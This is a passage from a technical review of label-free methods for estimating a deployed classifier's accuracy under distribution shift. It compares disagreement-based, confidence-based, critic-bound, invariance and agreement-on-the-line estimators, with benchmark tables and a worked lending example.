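Mean confidence fails as an estimate of accuracy under label shift. *Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (2021) explains that even an ideal, perfectly calibrated model needs a correction when label frequencies change. The lender's model had a mean confidence of 91.6% when its accuracy was 84%. Calibration also affects some methods for estimating the new label frequencies. In a two-label example in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* (2020), the error of one such method is proportional to both the size of the shift and the model's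 calibration error.

One test for distinguishing label shift from concept shift checks whether the inputs typical of each label have changed, but *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) notes that the test needs enough labelled cases for every label. Without labels, the choice between these assumptions has to rest on knowledge of the field. For example, label shift is plausible in a flu outbreak if the illness becomes more common but its symptoms stay the same.

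*Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2022) proposes a weaker assumption called sparse joint shift. It allows the labels and a few features to change together in any way, as long as the distribution of the remaining features stays the same for given values of the label and the shifted features. This includes label shift, where no feature shifts with the labels, and covariate shifts that involve only a few features. In the paper's example, customers become more likely to leave a company in some states and less likely in others, but those who leave in a given state still resemble those who left there before.

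This works like a separate label-shift calculation for each state, and it can reveal some changes in the relation between input and label. If the lender also recorded overdraft use, and future defaulters used overdrafts more, a wave of layoffs would appear as more overdraft use among salaried applicants. The analyst does not need to know in advance which features have shifted. Chen and colleagues prove that the new joint distribution is identifiable if, for every candidate set of shifted features, the distributions of the remaining features under the different labels are linearly independent. This rules out shifts that involve more than half of the features. *Sparse joint shift in multinomial classification* (2023) gives the more general condition that the shifted features must not contain all the information the inputs hold about the label.

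Chen and colleagues tested their method on records of COVID-19 tests. In the reference data, 40% of both younger and older people tested positive. They raised the rate to 50% for the younger group and 80% for the older one, which changed the model's accuracy by 15.5 points. Their method estimated a change of 16.7 points, while a label-shift method estimated 26.3 and a covariate-shift method estimated 1.6. The simulated shift exactly fits the assumption behind Chen and colleagues' method, so the test mainly shows how inaccurate the other two methods can be when their own assumptions do not hold.

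Their results on real differences between states and between years are better evidence. They trained a model on data from one state or year and estimated how its accuracy would change on another. The figures are root-mean-square errors in percentage points. Chen and colleagues' method has two versions.

| Data | Sparse joint shift, continuous version | Sparse joint shift, discrete version | Label-shift method | Covariate-shift method |
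| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employment, by state | 2.9 | 3.0 | 5.2 | 5.2 |
| Income, by state | 1.9 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.4 |
| Insurance, by year | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 5.0 |

The weaker assumption helped in most of these comparisons, although on the insurance data the discrete version did slightly worse than the label-shift method. An error of two or three points is still large for a lender that wants to detect a three-point loss. The error also tended to grow as more features shifted together with the labels. If the inputs do not change, as in world B, the method estimates no change in accuracy.

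## When disagreement between models equals their error

For some neural networks, the disagreement rate between two models trained by the same recipe is almost the same as each model's error rate. The two rates need not match, since models that are each wrong on 10% of cases could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 20% of cases, depending on how many mistakes they share.

### The match on image classifiers

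Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, trained pairs of networks with the same architecture on separate random subsets of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Networks trained on fewer images were less accurate, but the rate at which a pair agreed on test images stayed close to their accuracy. Two networks that were each right half the time agreed about half the time. The same was roughly true of kernel methods and of decision trees on 92 smaller data sets. All of these models had fitted their training data without error, which matters to the result.

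Training on separate subsets limits each model to part of the labelled data. Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement*, found that separate subsets are unnecessary. They trained networks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and varied what differed between the two runs. The table gives averages over 100 models. Its last column shows how far the models' collective votes are from calibration, as explained below.

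| What differs between the runs | Error | Disagreement | Calibration error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training data and starting weights | 33.6% | 34.8% | 0.044 |
| Training data only | 34.1% | 35.4% | 0.049 |
| Starting weights only | 33.7% | 30.7% | 0.098 |
| Order of the training data only | 33.5% | 30.2% | 0.101 |

When the two networks were trained on different data, their disagreement exceeded their error by just over one point. When they were trained on the same data, it was about three points lower than the error, presumably because the networks had learned some of the same mistakes. Disagreement also tracked the small differences in error that came from changing a network's width, learning rate or batch size. It deviated more from the error for simple fully connected networks trained on all of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

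A monitoring team has labels for its reference data, so it can measure a three-point gap between the disagreement rate and the error rate there and subtract it. This correction works on new data only if the gap stays the same, which depends on why the two rates match.

### A proof for two labels

For a group of inputs where 80% of training runs predict A and 20% predict B, two independent runs disagree 32% of the time. The first predicts A and the second B in 16% of cases (0.8 × 0.2), and the reverse happens in another 16%.

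Suppose the true label is A for 80% of these inputs and B for the other 20%. A run errs when it predicts B on the first group (0.8 × 0.2 = 16% of all inputs) or A on the second (0.2 × 0.8 = 16%). Each run therefore errs 32% of the time, which is also how often two runs disagree.

If the label is instead A only half the time, the same runs still disagree 32% of the time, but each one now errs 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 50% of the time.

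In general, if a share q of runs predicts A and the label is A for a share a of the group,

disagreement = 2q(1 − q)

error = a(1 − q) + (1 − a)q

error − disagreement = (q − a)(2q − 1)

Disagreement equals error when a = q. If the runs favour A and predict it more often than it occurs, disagreement understates the error, in the example by 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18, or 18 percentage points.

Jiang and colleagues extend this to a whole data set. They treat all the runs that a training recipe could produce as one ensemble and record, for each input, the share of runs voting for each class. The ensemble is calibrated if, among the inputs for which a share q of runs votes for a class, a fraction q belongs to that class. Expected disagreement then equals expected error within every group of inputs with the same vote, and so overall. With more than two classes, calibration after pooling the classes is enough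 for the overall equality. The calibration error in the table measures the departure from this pooled condition and is an upper bound on the gap between error and disagreement. The bound is loose (0.044 against an actual gap of 0.012 in the first row), but the two rows with the larger gaps also have the larger calibration errors.

In *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, Kirsch and Gal give a much shorter proof. The disagreement rate is one minus the average share of runs that give the same answer as a randomly chosen run, and the error rate is one minus the average share that give the true label. Pooled calibration means that these two shares have the same distribution, so their averages are equal. On this view, the disagreement rate is the error the ensemble would have if its vote shares were correct. The equality therefore needs nearly the same assumption as using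 mean confidence to estimate accuracy, with votes in place of the model's predicted probabilities.

### Groups of cases, single cases and cautious models

The equality holds for groups and usually fails for single cases. For example, suppose 80% of runs label each of five images A and the other 20% label it B, but four of the images are really A and one is B. Two runs disagree 32% of the time on every image. A run errs 20% of the time on each of the four A images and 80% of the time on the B image, which averages 32%. Nakkiran and Bansal confirmed that the match on CIFAR-10 also holds on average rather than for each image, so disagreement can estimate an error rate without showing which predictions are wrong.

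Chen, Lukasik and colleagues (2023), in *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off*, tested whether disagreement matches error on individual images. For each test image, they compared how much the probabilities from separately trained networks varied with how far the average probabilities were from the right answer. The variance roughly equalled the squared distance, but only for large networks and images that they classified correctly. On misclassified images, the squared distance exceeded the variance, so disagreement among models understates the error on the cases that matter most for monitoring.

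The proof also requires the votes to be as uncertain as the labels, and for many good models they are not. The invented lender's model predicts "will repay" for everyone, and with enough data every retrained copy would do the same. The copies would never disagree, yet each would be wrong on 8% of applicants, even though the model's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. If each answer were instead drawn at random from those probabilities, disagreement and error would both be 14%. However, that is the error rate of random drawing, which is a worse decision rule than the one the lender uses.

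An experiment by Nakkiran and Bansal suggests why their networks behave differently. They trained a network to separate animals from objects after relabelling 30% of the cats as objects. The best guess for any cat was still "animal", but the network called roughly 30% of new cats objects. A network that fits its training data perfectly, errors included, seems to reproduce the frequencies of the labels instead of always choosing the most likely one. Methods that average many models, such as random forests, came much closer to always choosing the most likely label. Nakkiran and Bansal also do not expect predictions to match the label distribution in models that fit their training data imperfectly. Credit and hospital models are often one of these two kinds, so a team using one would have to check the match on its own reference data first.

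### What happens when the data change

Jiang and colleagues tested whether disagreement matches error under distribution shift. They used PACS, a benchmark that shows the same seven kinds of object as photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. They started with networks already trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, then trained pairs of them further on one style and tested them on all four.

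| Trained on | Tested on | Error | Disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs | Photographs | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Photographs | Paintings | 33.2% | 26.5% |
| Photographs | Cartoons | 67.2% | 21.0% |
| Photographs | Sketches | 71.8% | 25.0% |
| Cartoons | Paintings | 25.6% | 25.3% |
| Paintings | Sketches | 38.7% | 36.4% |

By their count, the equality held approximately for nine of the twelve changes of style. That count is generous, since one of the nine has a gap of ten points. Disagreement was within three points of the error in only five of the twelve. It was lower than the error in eleven, which is dangerous for a monitor because it would underestimate the error.

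Disagreement worked better as an alarm. For the networks trained on photographs, it rose from 3% to more than 20% on every other style, which any sensible threshold would have caught. But it did not rank the styles correctly by error. Disagreement was lower on cartoons than on paintings, although the error on cartoons was twice as high. The networks were evidently making many of the same mistakes on cartoons. The same problem arises when language models share errors. A later method, agreement-on-the-line, does not require disagreement to equal error and instead fits a linear relation across many models.

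Kirsch and Gal object to the theory itself. The calibration error limits the gap between error and disagreement, so the guarantee weakens as calibration worsens. They trained 25 networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on new CIFAR-10 images and on CINIC-10, which adds shrunken ImageNet photographs of the same ten classes. They then measured calibration as they included images with increasing disagreement between the networks. Calibration worsened as disagreement grew, both on CINIC-10 and on the CIFAR-10 images, which had no distribution shift. They found the same pattern on ImageNet and PACS. The guarantee is therefore weakest when disagreement is high, which is when someone monitoring a model would want to rely on it.

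The same experiments partly support the method. As disagreement rose, the gap between error and disagreement levelled off, and error kept rising almost linearly with disagreement. Calibration error kept growing, so calibration cannot explain the close match. The critique therefore weakens the guarantee more than the estimate. The PACS table gives stronger evidence against the estimate.

Kirsch and Gal also objected that checking calibration requires labels. Jiang and colleagues accepted this point after reading a preprint of the critique and added it as a caveat to the final version of their paper. They suggest that calibration can perhaps be assumed when the test data come from the same source as the training data. That is little help in monitoring, where the source may have changed. Nakkiran and Bansal had already warned that their version of the claim degrades on data from a different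 source.

### A critic trained to disagree

Because retrained models can make the same mistakes, Rosenfeld and Garg, in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, train a "critic" model to match the deployed model's predictions on reference data and disagree with them on new data. If the critic can't disagree much on the new data, the deployed model's error there is probably low.

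The disagreement discrepancy is the critic's disagreement rate with the model on new data minus its disagreement rate on reference data. If the critic's place were taken by the true labels, this difference would be exactly the rise in the model's error. Rosenfeld and Garg assume that the true labels produce a discrepancy no larger than the critic's. With n reference cases and m new ones, it follows that, with probability at least 1 − δ,

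new error ≤ reference error + discrepancy + √[(n + 4m) × ln(1/δ) / (2nm)]

Suppose a model has an 8% error on reference data, and the best critic contradicts it on 1% of reference cases and 15% of new ones. The discrepancy is 14 points, so the new error is at most 22% plus the square-root term, which allows for sampling error. With δ at 1%, that term is 10.7 points for 1,000 cases in each period and 3.4 points for 10,000, so even the larger sample would not be enough to rule out a three-point loss.

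A critic that could learn any rule would match the model on every reference case and contradict it on every new one, so the error bound would be 100%. But a critic that is too simple might miss errors the model makes. Rosenfeld and Garg use linear rules applied either to the network's internal features or to its final class scores. They argue that nobody picks the true labels to make the model look bad, whereas the critic is trained to make it look bad. If every simple rule that fits the old data implies a low error on the new data, they consider a low error more likely than a very complicated rule behind the true labels.

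This is a judgement about plausibility, and Rosenfeld and Garg acknowledge that their assumption is equivalent to the bound it supports, apart from sampling error. The set-up also uses a single labelling rule for both periods, which excludes concept shift. When layoffs triple the default rate among the lender's salaried applicants, the new applicants look just like the old ones, so no critic can agree with the model on one group and disagree with it on the other. The discrepancy is therefore about zero, and the bound stays at 8% plus the sampling term, while the true error is 16%.

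They tested the method on 11 image benchmarks that included satellite and medical images, with accuracy losses of up to 70 points. The table compares it with two confidence-based estimates. The third column gives the share of shifts in which the true error was no higher than predicted.

| Method | Average distance from true error | True error within prediction | Average overestimate of accuracy, where it occurred |
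| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mean confidence | 10.6 points | 12% | 11.8 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.7 points | 30% | 8.4 points |
| Critic on internal features | 28.1 points | 100% | none |
| Critic on final scores | 15.0 points | 98.9% | 0.1 points |
| Critic on final scores, without the sampling term | 8.3 points | 76% | 7.2 points |

An estimate that was too high as often as too low would have about 50% in the third column. The two confidence-based estimates have far less, so they were too optimistic about most shifts. The bound from the critic on final scores held in 98.9% of cases, close to the 99% guaranteed by its setting of δ. The tradeoff was that the bound was off by 15 points on average. Part of that gap came from small samples. Some test sets had as few as 68 images, and at that size the sampling term alone is at least 18 points.

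An alternative is to add a safety margin to a simpler estimate. Rosenfeld and Garg tried this by choosing the margin on all but one benchmark and testing it on the one left out. The adjusted estimates did not quite reach the intended reliability, and they were further from the true error than the critic's bound.

They also predicted that their method would fail on networks designed to learn internal features that look the same for old and new data, because such features give a critic little information for telling the two apart. For these networks, the bound on final scores held in only 75% of cases. The bound on internal features held in every case but was off by 19 points on average.

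A bound this loose can reassure a team that a large shift has not ruined a model, but it is poorly suited to detecting a small drop in performance. A high bound shows only that a simple rule exists under which the model would be failing, not that it is failing. The monitoring methods Detectron and D3M also look for models that disagree on new data, but use them to raise an alarm rather than to bound the error.

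### Disagreement without a loss of accuracy

Disagreement can also rise when accuracy has not fallen. Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, gives a near example using data from chemical air sensors. She trained two linear models to infer air temperature from humidity and chemical sensor readings, with each model using different chemical sensors. She trained them on an early stretch of the data and tested them on a later one, after a gap during which the sensors could have drifted. The two models had similar errors in both periods, and neither lost much accuracy in the later one. Yet their outputs diverged, by an amount and in a direction that depended on the true temperature. An alarm based on the difference between their outputs could have gone off while both models were still about as accurate as before.

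The example is limited evidence about retraining. The models predict a number instead of a class, and they use different inputs, whereas retrained copies of one model would use the same ones. Žliobaitė was also asking a different question, whether such models can serve as measuring instruments, and for that purpose the divergence is itself a failure.

Disagreement between classifiers can also rise without any loss of accuracy when the models share fewer of their mistakes. Suppose two models are each wrong on 10% of cases every month. If they make the same mistake on three-quarters of those cases, they disagree on 5% of all cases. If they share only a quarter of their mistakes the next month, their disagreement triples to 15%.

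## Benchmark experiments on confidence, consistency and agreement

A model's calibration varies from one data set to the next, and so does how often it makes the same mistakes as a retrained copy. Researchers therefore test label-free signals on benchmarks. They run trained models on many test sets that differ from the training data, compute a signal without the labels, and then use the labels to check how closely the signal tracked accuracy. In a 2026 comparison on image classifiers, the best estimates of accuracy were off by six to seven points on average. Other recent comparisons rank the methods differently.

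### Recent rankings

*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared nine existing methods and variants with its own method. The experiments used image classifiers of several architectures, saved at different stages of training, and 18 groups of shifted test sets. The table shows how far, on average, the estimated error rate was from the true one for seven of the methods.

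| Method | Average error |
| --- | --- |
| Disagreement between two retrained models | 14.9 points |
| Difference of confidences | 12.7 points |
| Mean confidence | 12.3 points |
| Average thresholded confidence | 8.5 points |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7.7 points |
| Confidence optimal transport with a threshold | 6.7 points |
| Fused reference alignment prediction | 6.5 points |

Confidence optimal transport measures how far the model's predicted probabilities are from an expected mix of labels. Li and colleagues' fused reference alignment prediction adds predictions from CLIP, a model trained on a large collection of captioned images. The method rescales CLIP's probabilities to resemble those of the deployed model, blends the two sets, and checks how well the deployed model's predictions match the blend.

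When Li and colleagues replaced CLIP's probabilities with random ones, the average error rose from 6.5 to 8.1 points, so most of the gain over average thresholded confidence came from CLIP. But treating CLIP's answers as the true labels gave an error of 10.3 points. Their method had the lowest error on only 6 of the 18 groups. On handwritten digits, its error was 12.4 points, compared with 2.0 for mean confidence.

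*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compares how closely 12 signals track accuracy. The best signals combine confidence with dispersity, which is how evenly a model spreads its predictions over the possible answers. A network that gives the same answer for nearly every blurred photograph can have high confidence, but its low dispersity suggests that something is wrong.

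The nuclear norm was the best signal overall. To compute it, the analyst puts the model's probabilities in a table with one row per case and one column per answer, adds up the table's singular values (which measure how much independent variation it contains), and divides by the largest possible sum. With two possible answers, the result is 1 if the model is certain about every case and gives each answer half the time. It is 0.71 if the model is certain but always gives the same answer, and 0.50 if it assigns both answers a probability of 50% in every case.

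The next table shows how well three signals tracked a fixed model's accuracy across altered test sets. The results are averages over three to five models. R² is the share of the variation in accuracy that a straight-line fit to the signal accounts for.

| Test sets | Difference of confidences | Average thresholded confidence | Nuclear norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.902 | 0.902 | 0.992 |
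| Bird species | 0.745 | 0.761 | 0.989 |
| ImageNet, flat corruptions such as blur | 0.874 | 0.859 | 0.981 |
| ImageNet, corruptions that depend on depth in the scene | 0.953 | 0.985 | 0.975 |

If accuracy varies across the test sets with a standard deviation of 20 points, an R² of 0.98 still leaves a typical error of 20 × √0.02, or about 2.8 points. That is close to the size of the loss that a lender with a three-point tolerance wants to detect. The analyst also needs labelled test sets from other shifts to fit the line that converts a nuclear norm into an accuracy.

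The test sets are also separate snapshots with no order in time, so a correlation across them cannot give a false alarm rate, a detection rate or a lead time.

Deng, Tu and colleagues also used the signals to rank many models on a single test set. On variants of ImageNet, the nuclear norm and average thresholded confidence both had rank correlations of about 0.94. On three harder data sets, the mean correlation was 0.86 for the nuclear norm and 0.55 for average thresholded confidence. On one of these, Camelyon17, a set of tissue slides that may show tumours, the correlations were 0.77 for the nuclear norm and 0.11 for average thresholded confidence.

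The nuclear norm works best when all the classes are fairly common. Deng, Tu and colleagues made some ImageNet classes rarer than others and found that the nuclear norm became less reliable once the rarest class had fewer than 40% as many images as the most common one. Mean confidence and the difference of confidences kept tracking accuracy. The invented lender has 8 defaulters for every 92 repayers, a ratio of 9%, so the nuclear norm's success on balanced image sets is little reason to choose it there.

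Other comparisons contradict the ranking in Li and colleagues' table. *ALSA* (2025), which introduces a method based on a network's raw scores, tested several older methods on three variants of CIFAR-10. Average thresholded confidence had a lower error than confidence optimal transport on all three, for example 1.3 points against 3.0 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the test set. On corrupted images, average thresholded confidence also beat both versions of the new method, with an error of 2.3 points against 4.2 and 5.1. In *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025), the difference of confidences did very well under covariate shift, although it had one of the largest errors in Li and colleagues' comparison. A published ranking is therefore weak evidence about which method suits a particular deployed model.

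An average error also does not distinguish overestimates of accuracy from underestimates. *ODD* (2025), which revises Rosenfeld and Garg's critic method, gets closer to the true accuracy than their original bound but overestimates it somewhat more often.

### Difference of confidences

Suppose a network has a mean confidence of 84% on reference data but is right only 70% of the time, so it is overconfident by 14 points. On new data, its mean confidence is 79%. Taken at face value, that is an estimate of 79% accuracy. The difference of confidences, which Guillory, Shankar and colleagues (2021) proposed in *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions*, uses only the change:

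estimated accuracy = reference accuracy − (reference mean confidence − new mean confidence)

In this example, the estimated accuracy is 70 − (84 − 79) = 65%. The method works with an uncalibrated model as long as the model's overconfidence stays the same on the new data. If the network is overconfident by 20 points there instead of 14, its true accuracy is 59% and the estimate is six points too high.

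Guillory and colleagues also tried a fitted version. On labelled test sets from other shifts, they measured how much accuracy fell for a given fall in confidence, then applied that relation to the new data. For 12 networks trained on ImageNet, they fitted the relation on artificial corruptions and tested it on natural shifts such as newly collected photographs, video frames, sketches and artistic renditions.

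| Method | Average error on natural shifts |
| --- | --- |
| Assume that accuracy has not changed | 23 points |
| Mean confidence | 9.2 points |
| Difference of confidences, not fitted | 7.2 points |
| Difference of confidences, fitted | 5.0 points |

The experiment also shows that good results on artificial corruptions may not carry over to natural shifts. The Fréchet distance measures how far a network's internal features have moved from their reference values. When Guillory and colleagues fitted it on some corruptions and tested it on others, it matched the difference of confidences, with an error of 3.9 points. On the natural shifts, it did worse than plain mean confidence. Tests on corruptions alone would therefore not have separated the Fréchet distance from the difference of confidences.

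Artificial corruptions are common in this research because they are easy to make. The standard collection, ImageNet-C, applies 19 kinds of corruption at five strengths to the same photographs, yielding 95 labelled test sets. Credit records and hospital data do not change in this way. The accuracy losses are also much larger than those most monitors are designed to detect. Across Guillory and colleagues' networks, accuracy averaged 33 points lower on corrupted images than on the originals.

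All the methods did badly on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a standard network misclassified them. Accuracy fell by 87 percentage points on average. The fitted difference of confidences was off by 39 points, and by 29 when Guillory and colleagues fitted it on natural shifts instead of corruptions. Fraudulent payments may also be selected to fool the model, since fraudsters look for payments that get through, but most monitored data are not.

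Fitting on corruptions also has a drawback when the network was trained on corrupted images. The fitted method improved on mean confidence for every network except one, whose training combined two techniques for making networks robust to corruptions. For a network like this, the relationship between drops in confidence and drops in accuracy on corrupted images may not hold under other shifts.

### Average thresholded confidence

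Average thresholded confidence replaces the mean with a count. The ten reference cases below have the same mean confidence and accuracy as in the last example, and the ten new cases have the same mean confidence.

| Reference confidence | Prediction | New confidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.99 | Right | 0.98 |
| 0.97 | Right | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | Right | 0.91 |
| 0.92 | Right | 0.88 |
| 0.90 | Wrong | 0.83 |
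| 0.86 | Right | 0.77 |
| 0.81 | Right | 0.72 |
| 0.74 | Right | 0.69 |
| 0.66 | Wrong | 0.61 |
| 0.58 | Wrong | 0.55 |

The model is wrong on three of the ten reference cases, so the analyst picks a cut-off with three reference cases below it, such as 0.78. Five of the new cases fall below 0.78, so the estimated error rate and accuracy are both 50%. From the same confidences, the unfitted difference of confidences gives an accuracy estimate of 65%, and mean confidence gives 79%.

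The cut-off only has to be set so that the number of cases below it matches the number of errors. It does not have to separate right predictions from wrong ones. In the example, the model is wrong on a case with a confidence of 0.90 and right on one with 0.74. The method assumes that the two numbers will still match on the new data.

Ten cases are far too few in practice. Any cut-off between 0.74 and 0.81 fits the reference data, and 0.76 would have given an estimate of 60% instead of 50%. Even with a known cut-off, an estimated accuracy of 80% has a standard error of 2.8 points with 200 new cases and 0.4 points with 10,000. Benchmark results on thousands of images are therefore weak evidence of how well the method would work on a small hospital's weekly cases.

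Garg and colleagues tested the method on images and text. The table gives average errors in percentage points after temperature scaling. For these results, they applied the cut-off to the entropy of the model's probabilities, which worked slightly better than confidence on most of the data.

| Data and shift | Mean confidence | Difference of confidences | Disagreement of two models | Average thresholded confidence |
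| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10, corruptions | 11.9 | 11.1 | 6.6 | 3.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 6.2 | 0.8 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 17.9 | 1.6 |
| 17 groups of living things, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 9.9 | 4.2 |
| 17 groups of living things, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 23.5 | 11.4 |
| 26 groups of objects, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 29.6 | 18.3 |

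The last two rows come from tests in which each broad class contains kinds of animal or object that the network never saw in training. For example, a network might learn "dog" from some breeds and then have to recognise others. Average thresholded confidence still had the lowest error, but an error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most uses. A lender would face a similar problem if it started accepting students after training its model on data that included none.

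Garg and colleagues fitted a line to the difference of confidences on labelled shifts with familiar subgroups and applied it to new subgroups. For the living things, the fit reduced the error from 24.4 to 13.3 points, but average thresholded confidence had an error of only 10.2 points without any fit. The relation between confidence and accuracy was different for the new subgroups.

Roschewitz and Glocker (2023) proposed a distance check that flags inputs whose internal features in the network lie too far from those of the training data. The accuracy estimate then does not rely on the model's confidence in those inputs.

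Garg and colleagues also described a simple case in which their method is exact. A classifier uses one feature that always indicates the label and another that only tends to go with it, as a snowy background might go with photographs of wolves. If the second feature becomes less reliable in the new data and nothing else changes, the old cut-off still gives the correct accuracy. If the cases also move closer to the boundary between the two labels, the method overestimates accuracy.

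The good results in the table also depend on which networks were tested. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, Li and colleagues found an error of about 14 points for average thresholded confidence, compared with about 4 in Garg and colleagues' tests. Part of the gap may be because Li and colleagues included networks from several stages of training, and a later study of agreement found that the method does poorly on weaker networks.

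### Consistency under altered inputs

Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, tested a stability signal. They ran a network on an image and on a rotated or greyscale copy, and scored the pair as follows:

effective invariance = √(confidence on the original × confidence on the copy) if both answers are the same, and 0 if they differ

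If the network labels both images "cat" with confidences of 0.9 and 0.4, the score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. If both confidences are 0.9, the score is 0.9. If the second label is "dog", the score is 0, whatever the confidences. The score for a test set is the average over all its images. Unlike the flip rate, this score is also lowered by labels that stay the same but have low confidence.

Deng, Gould and Zheng computed the score for 150 networks on eight versions of ImageNet. For rotations of 90, 180 and 270 degrees, the score's correlation with accuracy across the networks was above 0.88 on every version. For greyscale copies, the correlation was above 0.84 on the three versions they report. The correlation was weaker where accuracy was very low. On two hard test sets where 83 of the networks were right less than 20% of the time, the rank correlation was between 0.70 and 0.86.

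They also compared effective invariance with its two components, consistency and confidence. Consistency is the share of images whose predicted class stays the same after rotation, and confidence is measured on the original image alone. Both tracked accuracy across networks on the standard validation images. On sketches, artistic renditions and ImageNet-A, confidence no longer correlated strongly with accuracy, and effective invariance did better than consistency. The combined score was therefore more informative than either component on the shifted images, where a monitor would need it.

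The choice of stability measure also matters. The Jensen-Shannon divergence compares the full sets of probabilities for the original and the copy, with low values meaning they are similar. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.86 on the standard images, but between −0.30 and 0.13 on three harder image sets. Deng, Gould and Zheng explain that on hard images a network tends to spread its probabilities over many answers, so the two sets of probabilities look alike even if the top answer has changed.

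The scores of six fixed networks also tracked their accuracy across the ImageNet-C test sets, with correlations above 0.90. This result is more relevant to monitoring, which follows one network as its data change, than the comparison of 150 networks on one test set, which helps a team choose a network. However, all of the ImageNet-C shifts were corruptions. The relation between score and accuracy may also be different for a network designed to ignore rotations, because its answers would stay the same when an image was rotated, even if they were wrong.

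Ng, Cho and colleagues (2022), in *Predicting Out-of-Domain Generalization with Local Manifold Smoothness*, extended the idea to text. Their measure, later called neighbourhood invariance, uses ten altered copies of each case. They changed images or erased patches of them, and for text they replaced words or translated a sentence into another language and back. The score does not use the model's confidence. It is the share of copies that receive the most common answer, so if eight copies of a review get four stars and two get five, the score is 0.8.

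Ng and colleagues trained or collected 3,222 models, over 90% of them for text, and tested them on over 100 pairs of training and test domains. In a typical pair, models were trained on reviews of one kind of product and tested on reviews of another. Neighbourhood invariance beat the other measures in all but one combination of task and evaluation metric. To get a wide enough range of accuracies, they trained some models on partly wrong labels, so the pool varied more than a set of carefully built models would.

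Their method of converting the score into an accuracy estimate needs labels. To estimate the accuracy of a book-review model on film reviews, they fitted a line to the scores and accuracies of models trained on reviews of other products, all measured on labelled film reviews. A team with those labels could measure its own model's accuracy directly. Ranking models by score needs no labels but doesn't give their accuracy.

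A high score does not guarantee high accuracy either. The lender's model gives everyone the same answer, so it would score 1 in every period, whatever the default rate.

### Agreement-on-the-line

Retrained networks do not have to disagree exactly as often as they err for their disagreement to be useful. Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, built on an earlier finding that, for many shifts, the accuracy of networks on new data is a nearly linear function of their accuracy on reference data. They found that agreement, the share of cases on which two networks give the same answer, often follows almost the same line. Fitting a line to agreement takes no labels from the new data. Their simpler method has five steps:

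1. Collect several networks for the same task and measure the accuracy of each on labelled reference data.
2. For every pair of networks, measure agreement on the reference data and on the new data.
3. Convert every percentage with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution, which stretches the scale near 0% and 100% and makes the relation straighter.
4. Fit the line Φ⁻¹(new agreement) = a × Φ⁻¹(reference agreement) + b, and check that the points lie close to it.
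5. Put each network's reference accuracy into the same line to estimate its accuracy on the new data.

A network that is right on 90% of CIFAR-10 images has a probit-transformed accuracy of 1.28. For CIFAR-10.1, Baek and colleagues found an agreement line with a = 0.857 and b = −0.205, which gives 0.893, or an estimated accuracy of 81.4%. The line they fitted to the true accuracies gives 80.6%, so the estimate is less than one point too high. For CIFAR-10.2, another newly collected set, the agreement line gives 80.2% and the accuracy line 75.7%, a difference of about 4.5 points. The check in step 4 would not have revealed this larger error, because the points lay very close to a line in both cases, with an R² above 0.99.

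A second version also uses how much each network agrees with the others on the new data. For each pair, working on the probit scale,

average new accuracy = new agreement + a × (average reference accuracy − reference agreement)

Suppose two networks are each right on 90% of reference cases, agree on 88% of them, and agree on 78% of new cases. With a = 0.85, the formula gives an accuracy of about 81% on the new cases. Each pair of networks provides one such equation, and with three or more networks the analyst can solve for the accuracy of each.

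Baek and colleagues tested these methods on collections of at least 50 networks for each shift. The table shows average errors in percentage points for the second version and three others. For the two confidence methods, they reported the better of the results with and without temperature scaling.

| Data and shift | Agreement-on-the-line | Average thresholded confidence | Difference of confidences | Plain agreement |
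| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| ImageNetV2, newly collected photographs | 2.1 | 1.1 | 11.5 | 6.7 |
| Satellite images | 1.3 | 1.5 | 2.6 | 9.0 |
| Tissue slides (Camelyon17) | 5.5 | 11.9 | 13.6 | 6.8 |
| Wildlife camera images | 5.0 | 12.1 | 5.0 | 7.4 |

On the tissue slides and wildlife images, neither accuracy nor agreement followed a line closely (R² for agreement was 0.23 and 0.42, respectively), and the errors were larger, as expected under the method. A team could have seen the poor fit in agreement without any labels and known not to trust the estimate, while confidence methods have no comparable check.

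However, the check would miss the lender's concept shift. Agreement would not change, so all the points would lie on the diagonal and the fit would look perfect. Baek and colleagues observed that the two lines regularly match in benchmarks, but they offer no proof of this.

It also held only for neural networks in their tests. For random forests, nearest-neighbour methods and linear models trained on raw images, the agreement line had a different slope or height from the accuracy line. A bank that uses decision trees could not assume the method works.

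Baek and colleagues also applied the method to copies of a single network saved at intervals during one training run, which avoids training dozens of networks separately. The estimates were off by 2.2 points on CIFAR-10.1 and 3.6 points on ImageNetV2, somewhat more than with separately trained networks.

### Fine-tuned foundation models

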